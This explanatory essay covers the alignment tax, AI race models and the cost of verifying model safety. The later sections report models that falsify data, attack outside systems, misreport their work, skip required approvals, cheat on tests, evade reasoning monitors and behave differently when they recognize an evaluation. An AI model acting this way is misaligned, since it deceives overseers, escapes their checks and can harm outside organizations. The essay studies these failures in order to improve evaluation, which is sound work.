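The definition of the tax can also determine whether a negative result is possible. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's test score after safety training from its score before, so an improvement counts as a negative tax. *SAVeR²* sets the tax to zero whenever reasoning stays the same or improves.

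Customers do value some safety improvements, however. For example, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 percent versus 41 percent) in tasks where the answer should have come only from the user's text. The tax is more likely to be positive for protections that customers don't notice or don't want, such as readable reasoning and refusals to help with weapons.

### Discovery, application and delay

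Almost all these figures measure the alignment tax of applying a known method to an existing model. In a race, the effort needed to find the method also matters, as does the delay in deployment, which Leike called a time-to-deployment tax.

| Cost | Who pays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whoever finds the method, once | No total known; 29 people signed the second classifier paper, a year after the first |
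| Application | Every developer, for each model | 1.8% of GPT-3's training compute for InstructGPT; about 1% of running costs for the newer classifiers; 7 or 31 points of accuracy in *Safety Tax* |
| Delay | Every developer, in calendar time | 10 to 15 minutes of training in *Safety Tax*, without the time needed to collect data or test the result |

A method can have a small tax in one row and a large tax in another. The newer classifiers cost little to run, but only after a large team had worked on them. The training in *Safety Tax* took at most 15 minutes on eight computer chips, so it caused almost no delay, but one version halved the model's accuracy.

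A developer loses time to discovery only if it needs a method that nobody has found yet. Suppose finding one takes two years and applying it adds 1 percent to costs. If researchers publish the method before anyone can build the system it is meant for, every developer pays 1 percent more and loses almost no time. If the system can be built before the method is found, a leader six months ahead must either give up its lead while it searches or go on without the method. None of these experiments measures the development time of a whole project, which is what Yudkowsky's estimate was about.

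The published figures could also overstate the future tax, since engineers keep making known methods cheaper. The cost of running Anthropic's classifiers fell by a factor of almost 30 in about a year. But the figures understate the tax for full alignment, because they cover only partial success. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B still gave harmful answers to three in ten harmful questions, and nobody knows what it would have taken to prevent the rest without damaging its reasoning.

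Measurements on current models also don't show how large the alignment tax would be for much more capable ones. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their approach did not directly deal with the problems that arise only in systems more capable than people. If no known method works on such a system, there is no aligned version to compare with the unaligned one, so no experiment can measure the tax. However much the developer is willing to spend, its only options are to keep searching for a method, leave the system unused or deploy it unaligned.

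## Whether developers turn cheaper safety into more speed

When the race model of Armstrong and colleagues is extended to include an alignment tax, lowering the tax never makes the winner less safe. But the model fixes each team's capability before the race begins, so a team can use a lower tax only to take more precautions. A real developer can also offset a gain in safety by training a stronger model or releasing it sooner, which economists call risk compensation.

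### Safer cars and faster driving

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. According to the EA Forum post *notes on risk compensation*, many later studies of other safety measures found little or no such offsetting, but studies of NASCAR stock-car racing found a lot. Racing drivers have more to gain from the extra risk, since going slightly faster may win them the race, while a reckless commuter saves only a few minutes. The post suggests that AI companies may already be offsetting safety gains. Training on human feedback makes a model more reliable, which may make a company comfortable releasing a more capable one.

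The post also contains a small model of a single developer without rivals. Other people do an amount *S* of safety work, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), so doubling the safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and a success is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the AI. The developer maximizes

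exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*),

and the best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no deployment at all if *S* is smaller than *k*. The table shows the results for *k* = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Risk | Capability, limit of 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
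| 10 | 9 | 59% | 3 | 26% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 3 | 10% |

Without a limit, every addition to safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer prefers to take most of the improvement as capability. This is rational for the developer, whose expected payoff rises from 1 to about 11 between the top and bottom rows. If *k* is 0, meaning that the developer thinks life without AI is no better than a catastrophe, the risk stays at 63 percent however much safety work anyone does.

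With a limit, the risk rises and then falls as safety improves. Aviation probably followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Early safety improvements led more people to fly, and later ones made each flight safer because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

### Offsetting between rivals

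Competition gives a developer another reason to trade a safety gain for more performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this in the *safety-performance tradeoff model*. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version, introduced the model with a hypothetical scenario. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. The puzzle is why, some years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

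In the model, a company that wants more performance has to accept less safety. A breakthrough raises the safety a company can achieve at each level of performance. Everyone would be safer if companies kept their performance where it was. But each company can now build something more powerful at a risk it already found acceptable, and it expects its rivals to do the same, so competition can use up the entire safety gain.

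Companies stop turning cheaper safety into more speed when they reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. From then on, cheaper safety always lowers the risk. Total safety may not improve until the alignment tax is low enough to bring companies to this boundary. Companies that care little about safety may be there already, so a small cut in the tax helps most with them. With more cautious companies, it may only encourage them to take more risk.

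A breakthrough could even raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice, because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the contest would have to follow one particular formula. The model also assumes that safety research does not move the boundary. If that research also leads to more capable systems, companies have new room to offset the safety gains.

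*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states. Each state's knowledge of the technology rises by chance from level 1 to level 3, where the technology becomes completely safe. Until then, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one example, the leader is at level 2 and its rival is at level 1. Losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster.

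The table shows what happens as safety research makes the most powerful version less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues report that behavior changes at about 20 and 17 percent, and the last column follows from their formulas.

| Risk from the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
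| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version; both deploy the most powerful one if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 5% | The same | 5% |

An improvement from 22 to 16 percent more than quadruples the chance of disaster. Further research helps only after that, and in this example even a reduction to 5 percent leaves the race slightly more dangerous than at the start. These are the best cases, because Stafford and colleagues count only the least risky equilibrium when there are several. They found the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

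Enmity between rivals raises the danger or leaves it unchanged, but it also makes safety research more reliable at reducing that danger. Bitter rivals already deploy their most powerful AI systems at high levels of risk, so a safety improvement won't lead them to take more. Friendlier rivals hold back their most powerful systems, and a modest improvement may persuade them to deploy them. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety method until it removes most of the risk, or work on making weaker systems safer so that states choose those instead. The second suggestion seems easier to follow, since researchers rarely know in advance how much of the risk a method will remove.

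### Cheaper chips and faster safety research

An alignment tax can also determine whether cheaper computing power makes a race safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the computing power a developer puts into it. The odds of avoiding a disaster are

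*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ),

where *X*ₛ is the computing power for safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly their results grow with computing power. The tax is θ. If θ is 1, a system with twice the performance needs twice as much safety output for the same odds, and if θ is 0, performance does not make safety any harder.

A developer that multiplies both budgets by *c* multiplies its odds of safety by *c*^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues found that between identical rivals, cheaper computing power makes the race safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when θ is above it. If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is 1, and doubling both budgets raises the odds of safety by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 but lowers them by 29 percent when θ is 2. With a low enough tax, falling chip prices would therefore make the race safer instead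 of more dangerous. But nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks, and Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model at many settings rather than proving them.

Helping just one developer has less predictable effects. A modest subsidy can reduce safety because the developer's rival neglects safety to keep up, while a very large one lets the recipient win easily and spend freely on safety. Subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often reduces safety too. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

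Fudenberg and Koh give a reason for more optimism. In their model, safety research advances at a fraction *g* of the top speed at which two firms can develop AI. A catastrophe threatens only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, so a firm can avoid all risk by *pacing*, which means advancing exactly as fast as that research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's (these are not the α and β of Jensen and colleagues). If the danger from being ahead of safety research is a constant λ, then

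- racing is an equilibrium when λ ≤ (1 − *g*) × α;
- pacing is an equilibrium when λ ≥ (1 − *g*) × (α − β).

With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. At three quarters of top speed, both are equilibria, and the firms may settle on either. At nine tenths, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is, because a firm that stays safe gives up only a tenth of its speed.

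The effect of a safety improvement therefore depends on what it changes. If safety research keeps up with capability, developers lose little by waiting, but research that only lowers λ makes it less dangerous to run ahead, which favors racing. Even fast safety research may not prevent racing. Fudenberg and Koh found that if the danger starts at zero and grows steadily with a firm's distance ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1.

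### How much of a safety gain a race gives back

Gan gives the most direct numerical estimate of offsetting, using a model of three developers. The model covers a *takeoff period* that begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Several inputs come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

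Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, a developer puts 50 percent of it into making AI more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the computing power used for it only doubles its pace. Halving the share spent on making AI more capable, to 25 percent, extends the period from 18 months to 22.

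Using a powerful system is dangerous, and so is each step to a stronger, unfamiliar one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of research at the 5 percent share cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay gives this knowledge time to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems.

A developer that arrives early is more likely, but not certain, to win the prize of commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by exp(κ). Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time. The prize makes up half of the industry's value at the end, a share written as π.

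**The hurdle.** Gan defines the *value of a month*, *V*, as the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. Total hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total of about 1.39. Suppose one of *N* developers speeds up enough to save itself a month. In its own calculation, it counts only *V*/*N* of added hazard, since its system carries one *N*th of the industry's danger. It gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because it gets its reward sooner, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds of winning the prize. It keeps speeding up until the two sides are equal, which happens when

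*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Now suppose a *common rule*, a limit that binds every developer, sets the pace that is best for them as a group. Everyone's arrival date moves by the same amount, so nobody's odds of winning change, and the chosen pace reflects the whole hazard. The condition is then *V* = *r*.

With three developers and *r* at 0.25 percent a month, the racing hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month and the hurdle under the common rule is 0.25 percent. A month of delay that lowers total hazard by 0.05 has a benefit twenty times the industry's loss from waiting, but no racing developer will accept it. The common rule would cut the research share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk from 75 percent to about 6 percent. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47 percent.

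Gan did not vary an alignment tax directly, but two of the paper's tests come close. One raises the share of computing power every developer spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, taking the difference from the share that serves customers. The other makes safety research more productive. In both, developers respond by putting more into capability research. The table compares the resulting risk with the risk if they had kept capability research at 50 percent. For the larger safety share, the risk at 50 percent is calculated from Gan's formulas.

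| Change | New research share | Risk at 50% research | Risk after developers respond | Gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of 25% | 75% (the maximum) | 46% | 53.6% | 26% |
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times as productive | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as productive | 95% (the maximum) | 32% | 44% | 29% |

So in this model developers offset only part of the gain, between 26 and 34 percent. Better safety research leaves less danger ahead, so at the old pace another month of delay is no longer worth 8.3 percent to a racing developer, and it speeds up. But it can't speed up much, because going from 50 to 75 percent research shortens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 16. In two of the four rows, developers also run out of computing power to move, and they might have offset more of the gain if they had been able to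 go faster.

A 54 percent chance of catastrophe is still terrible, and a common rule would cut it to 4.1 percent with the same 25 percent safety share. *Unilateral restraint*, in which one developer slows down without a promise from the others, does much less. When one developer cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

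To estimate how much of the danger is due to the prize, Gan compared the risk under racing with the risk under a common rule and calculated how much of the gap would close if speed no longer improved a developer's odds. Removing the prize closes 91 percent of the original gap if it is the first change, but only 39 percent if developers already have to count all the hazard they create. The average over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it causes gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight as it would if it counted all of it. When Gan set the full-speed risk at 25 percent instead of 75, the figures fell to 69 and 20 percent, with an average of 44 percent, so the neglected harm to others mattered slightly more than the prize.

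Gan presents the inputs as illustrations, not estimates, and chose κ so that racing developers would use half of their computing power for research. No value of κ produces that result if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. Developers in the model also pick one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't react when a rival pulls ahead.

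The model's treatment of safety effort matters most for the alignment tax. Developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, and would move all their customer computing power into safety if they could. Gan therefore fixes the safety share. Raising it to 25 percent costs developers no revenue, though it lowers the limit on research. The test is thus closer to giving developers extra safety for free than to charging them a realistic price, yet the race remains very dangerous.

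### When offsetting could be total

Gan's developers offset only part of each safety gain by going faster, largely because they are already going nearly as fast as they can. Developers could offset the whole gain if fear of a catastrophe kept their systems well below the capability they could reach, and if a new safety method worked as well on their most powerful systems as on weaker ones. A commenter on *notes on risk compensation* doubted that developers are holding back much now. The post's author agreed, but thought there was a good chance that this would change once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies spoke in favor of slowing development. If they do slow down voluntarily, each advance in safety will give them a reason to speed up again. A common rule that capped capability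 would prevent them from doing so.

Offsetting also takes time. A new safety method lowers the risk from systems already in use, and risk rises again only when developers build or deploy something more dangerous in response. A study done soon after the method is introduced could therefore miss most of the offsetting.

Developers who overestimate a safety method can increase risk by more than the method reduced it. In the single-developer model with *k* = 0, suppose a new method doubles the effective amount of safety work but the developer believes the method has quadrupled it. The developer then deploys a system four times as capable, and the risk rises from 63 to 86 percent.

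## The cost of knowing that a system is safe

To avoid that mistake, a developer has to find out how well a safety method works before relying on it, which can take far longer than applying the method. A developer might align a system perfectly and still have no good reason to believe it had done so. Askell and colleagues' definition of responsible development requires both a tolerable risk of harm and an acceptable amount of evidence for the estimate of that risk.

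*Verification* here means establishing by evidence that a system is safe. An estimate of risk can change when only the evidence changes. In 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing its own increased uncertainty after incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests.

### A cheap method with a slow test

Suppose a safety method adds 2 percent to a developer's computing costs, but testing whether it worked takes three months. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival can easily pay the 2 percent. But if it waits for the test results and the rival does no testing, the rival finishes a month earlier. In Leike's terms, the method has a tiny performance tax but a time-to-deployment tax larger than the developer's lead. If the rival also had to test for three months, the leader would keep its two-month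 lead.

Armstrong's payoffs give a rough estimate of the risk the leader would accept to avoid the wait. Suppose waiting means certain defeat, the rival's system is sure to be safe, and enmity is 0.5, so a rival's success is worth half as much as one's own. Waiting is then worth 0.5, and releasing the untested system is worth the probability that it works, so the leader skips the tests unless it thinks the system is more likely to fail than to work. If the rival's system has a 20 percent chance of failing, waiting is worth 0.4, and the leader will accept up to a 60 percent risk of failure.

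Customers may not reward a developer that delays release for safety tests. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge. Until something goes wrong, a buyer may see no difference between a system that passed three months of tests and one released without them.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Some tests take long because they look for failures that hardly ever happen. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

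(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A developer that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above 1 percent. To lower that bound to one in a million, it needs about three million trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a system that handled a hundred million requests a day would fail about a hundred times a day.

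Published tests are much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm false labels would do. That rules out only rates above about 1 in 6,700. OpenAI also had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor found no misbehavior that was part of a broader misaligned plan. That rules out rates above about 1 in 18,000 on tasks of this kind.

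Rarer failures do occur. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models reached the live systems of outside organizations, or about one in every 47,000 runs. A test of 20,000 runs would have a 65 percent chance of missing a failure that rare, and a test of 54,218 runs would still have a 32 percent chance.

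Three million trials are affordable if each one is simple. Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic, has one AI model invent a scenario and simulate the people and software that the tested model deals with. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports costs of about $0.80 to $1.50 for each ordinary Petri audit and $19 to $34 for a more realistic kind. Three million ordinary audits would cost $2.4 million to $4.5 million, and three million realistic ones $57 million to $102 million. The bound also applies only to the version tested, so if a test reveals a fault and the developer retrains the model to remove it, the count, strictly speaking, has to start again.

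### Situations that tests leave out

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of how people will use the system, which they almost never are. Ahlqvist and colleagues worked from 149 scenario descriptions. Running each 20,000 times would produce about three million trials, but they would still cover only 149 kinds of situation.

Astra behaved very differently in two tests that used extremely hard hacking exercises. In one, OpenAI placed an easier but forbidden target near the real one. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never attacked it. In the other, the UK government's AI Security Institute simulated an exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to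 insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. A developer who ran only the first test would have seen a failure rate of zero, even though the rate was 12 percent in a fairly similar situation. OpenAI warns that the first result is limited evidence about other tasks.

Developers can find faults in fewer trials by testing situations likely to provoke them. But the failure rate in such tests is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, which developers need to know before release.

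Some faults also take time to appear. In the more realistic audits that Ahlqvist and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it had not taken, or skipped steps where it needed approval. It did this during long stretches of work, which the ordinary audits left less room for. Longer tests also take effort to build. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, and that it now needs much longer ones.

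A developer can't always shorten the delay by spending more on computers. With 10,000 copies of a system running at once, three million ten-minute trials take about two days, but three million week-long trials take almost six years. More computers allow more trials at once, but they don't make a hundred-hour trial any shorter.

How much a developer loses by stopping early also depends on how long a fault takes to appear. If three months of testing consist of many short, similar trials, a developer that stops after two months has done two thirds of them, and its upper bound on the failure rate is only 1.5 times as high as it would be after all three. If the fault appears only after ten weeks of continuous use, two months of testing will not reveal it.

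### Models that recognize a test

All this assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Many models can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests and which from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These scores are closer to an upper limit on awareness, because the benchmark asked the question outright and a model at work might never consider it.

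However, models do bring up being tested without being prompted. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Because of this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

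Forkast, a news site, reports that in Apollo's tests GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure is not necessarily better, because Sol may have suspected tests less often or may only have written down its suspicions less often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, a linear probe of the model's internal numbers, like the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers, could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance. A model can therefore represent the difference internally without ever mentioning it.

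Recognizing a test spoils it only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same when they state that they are being tested. But OpenAI writes that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it describes as very tentative, using a task on which Anthropic's models often cheat. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent.

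For its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored audits using an AI judge and measurements of the model's internal state. In 43 percent of the audits, it linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

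If the effect is real, more trials will not remove it. A developer that ran peralice's task three million times with the extra line would get a very precise estimate that Fable 5.2 cheats 7 percent of the time, but the model cheats about five times as often without the line.

It also makes good results harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, but was somewhat reassured by how openly the model cheated. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR calls this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", since it requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. A method that makes a model safe and one that teaches it to pass tests can produce the same scores, so a developer may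 have to pay for a different kind of evidence.

Making tests more lifelike helps somewhat. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the testing model draft several versions of each step, then had a second copy of the tested model criticize them and pick the most realistic. They then showed the tested model each audit alongside a record of real use and asked which looked more like real use. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. The more lifelike tests raised that share from 10 to 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2 to 7 percent for the more capable Opus 4.8. These audits cost $19 to $34 and drifted somewhat from the behavior they were meant to examine. Spending similar amounts on longer ordinary audits uncovered more bad behavior, but in less realistic situations.

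### How long developers test

The best-known evidence that competition shortens testing is a *Financial Times* report of April 2025 about OpenAI. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, and that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. When a journalist later asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

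The report relies on unnamed sources. A shorter test also isn't always worse, since a developer may have better tools than it had two years before, so the claim that the tests became less thorough is more worrying than the drop in the number of days.

Outside evaluators' access has varied a lot since then. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. In 2026, Apollo had a near-final version of Astra for three days and could run tests at high volume on only two of them. OpenAI also added delays that year. Before using Astra more widely internally, it required the model to pass new alignment tests and go through a period of restricted deployment, and it paused work that did not meet the new safeguards.

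Even evaluators with good access may not get a clear answer. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and its unedited reasoning. It tried to estimate the length of software tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It was measuring ability, but tests of alignment can run into the same problem.

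For a large developer, the time an audit takes matters more than its price. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a basic outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from several weeks to a few months, while a deeper one might cost $1 million or more. A company that spends billions on computing can easily pay that, but it might not have a few months to spare. For outsiders, money can be the obstacle. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running a single coding benchmark on some models costs thousands of dollars, which is a burden for small academic groups.

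### Letting machines do the testing

The main reason to expect verification to become cheaper is that AI systems can do much of it, and can start while a new model is still in training. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* is the best-documented example. It takes records of real use, removes the last response and has the new model write its own. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* reports that GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's older tests as tests 99.7 percent of the time, but the simulated ones only 5.1 percent of the time, about as often as it mistook real use for a test. OpenAI also compared the simulation's predictions with what happened after release, and they were off by a factor of ten or more for only one kind of misbehavior.

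Simulation let OpenAI test Astra on more than 54,000 tasks. It produced 34 flags for serious misbehavior by Astra, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. People could not have set up and read that many trials in the days Apollo had.

The method is less convincing for the newest models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original records. OpenAI puts more weight on another measure, in which an AI judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 43 percent of the time. Records of past use also can't include the new kinds of work that people will give a more capable system.

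Automated testing also depends on the AI that grades the results. OpenAI used a monitor to look for misbehavior in Astra's written reasoning, but found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information and could sometimes evade monitors when told to. People can misread the evidence too. When an automated grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was faulty, but a closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

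Starting tests early could still save a developer a lot of time. If it can do eleven weeks of a thirteen-week test on earlier versions of a model, only two weeks remain at the end, and a developer two months ahead keeps most of its lead. But this works only if the early results still hold for the finished model. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a 2026 LessWrong post, notes a substantial gap in ability between the final version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the early version that the UK AI Security Institute first reviewed. With a gap like that, a developer would at least have to repeat the tests whose results depend on the model's abilities, and new abilities might require tests that nobody has written yet.

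## How mistrust of rivals keeps a race going

A developer can test its own system thoroughly and still have to guess what its rivals will do with theirs. Askell and colleagues count that guess among five factors that determine whether competing companies will all take precautions. They say a company *cooperates* if it keeps its safety work at an acceptable level and *defects* if it lets that work fall below that level. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else.

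### Five factors behind cooperation

A company has more reason to cooperate when

- it is confident that the others will cooperate too (*high trust*);
- it gains a lot if everyone cooperates (*shared upside*);
- it loses little if it cooperates and the others defect (*low exposure*);
- it gains little by defecting while the others cooperate (*low advantage*);
- it expects to do badly if everyone defects (*shared downside*).

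A small alignment tax mainly limits how far a careful company falls behind a careless one. If safety work takes a week, a company that skips it gets only a week ahead. But knowing the tax is small doesn't help a company learn who its rivals are or what they want, so a small tax does not in itself create trust. It can help indirectly, because a company can more reasonably expect its rivals to cooperate when they have little to gain by defecting.

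Distrust can also reinforce itself, because a company that sees a rival trusting it less has reason to trust that rival less in return. Askell and colleagues describe a case where companies disagree about how dangerous a system is. The less cautious company sees little harm in cutting corners. Its more cautious rival expects this, so it doubts that the other company will match its restraint and fears what that company will release if it gets ahead. A little forgiveness can stop one mistake or misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also have time to earn trust and to punish those who break it, though very rapid progress in AI would leave them less time to do so.

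### A game between two developers

A game with invented numbers illustrates how the tax and trust interact. Two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. If both are careful or both are careless, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is careless, its chance of winning rises by *a* and its rival's falls by *a*. A careful winner's system is safe, but a careless winner's system destroys everything with probability 0.3, leaving both developers with 0. The alignment tax is *a*, the chance of winning that a developer gives up by being careful when its rival is careless.

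The table gives a developer's expected payoff.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 5 | 10 × (0.5 − *a*) |
| Developer is careless | 7 × (0.5 + *a*) | 3.5 |

Against a careful rival, being careful pays as long as *a* is below about 0.21. Against a careless rival, it pays only if *a* is below 0.15. There are therefore three possibilities:

- If *a* is below 0.15, a developer does best to be careful whatever its rival does.
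- If *a* is between 0.15 and about 0.21, it does best to be careful only if it trusts its rival to be careful too.
- If *a* is higher still, each developer gains by being careless, although both would be better off if both were careful (5 each instead of 3.5).

In the middle range, the trust a developer needs rises steeply with the tax. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, the developer should be careful when *p* is greater than (10*a* − 1.5)/(3*a*). This threshold is 21 percent when *a* is 0.16, 56 percent when *a* is 0.18 and 83 percent when *a* is 0.20.

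So if the tax is small enough, a developer has no reason to cut corners even when it is convinced that its rival will. How small the tax must be depends on how dangerous carelessness is. The lower limit, 0.15, is half of the 0.3 chance of disaster. If developers believed that carelessness carried only a 0.02 chance of disaster, the limit would be 0.01, and a precaution that reduced their chance of winning by 0.02 would not be worth taking.

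### Fear of a rival's victory

The developers in this game care only about their own prize. Suppose instead that a developer would be glad to see others succeed, but considers one rival careless, incompetent or ill-intentioned. It then wants to win to stop that rival from winning. Askell and colleagues note that a company might even release a system it considers worse than no system if it expected a rival's system to be worse still.

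A lower tax reduces this fear if the rival is just careless, since even a careless company has little reason to skip a precaution that adds little burden. But an incompetent rival could still get the precaution wrong. If the rival has bad intentions, a low tax might make its victory more frightening, because its AI would reliably carry out those intentions.

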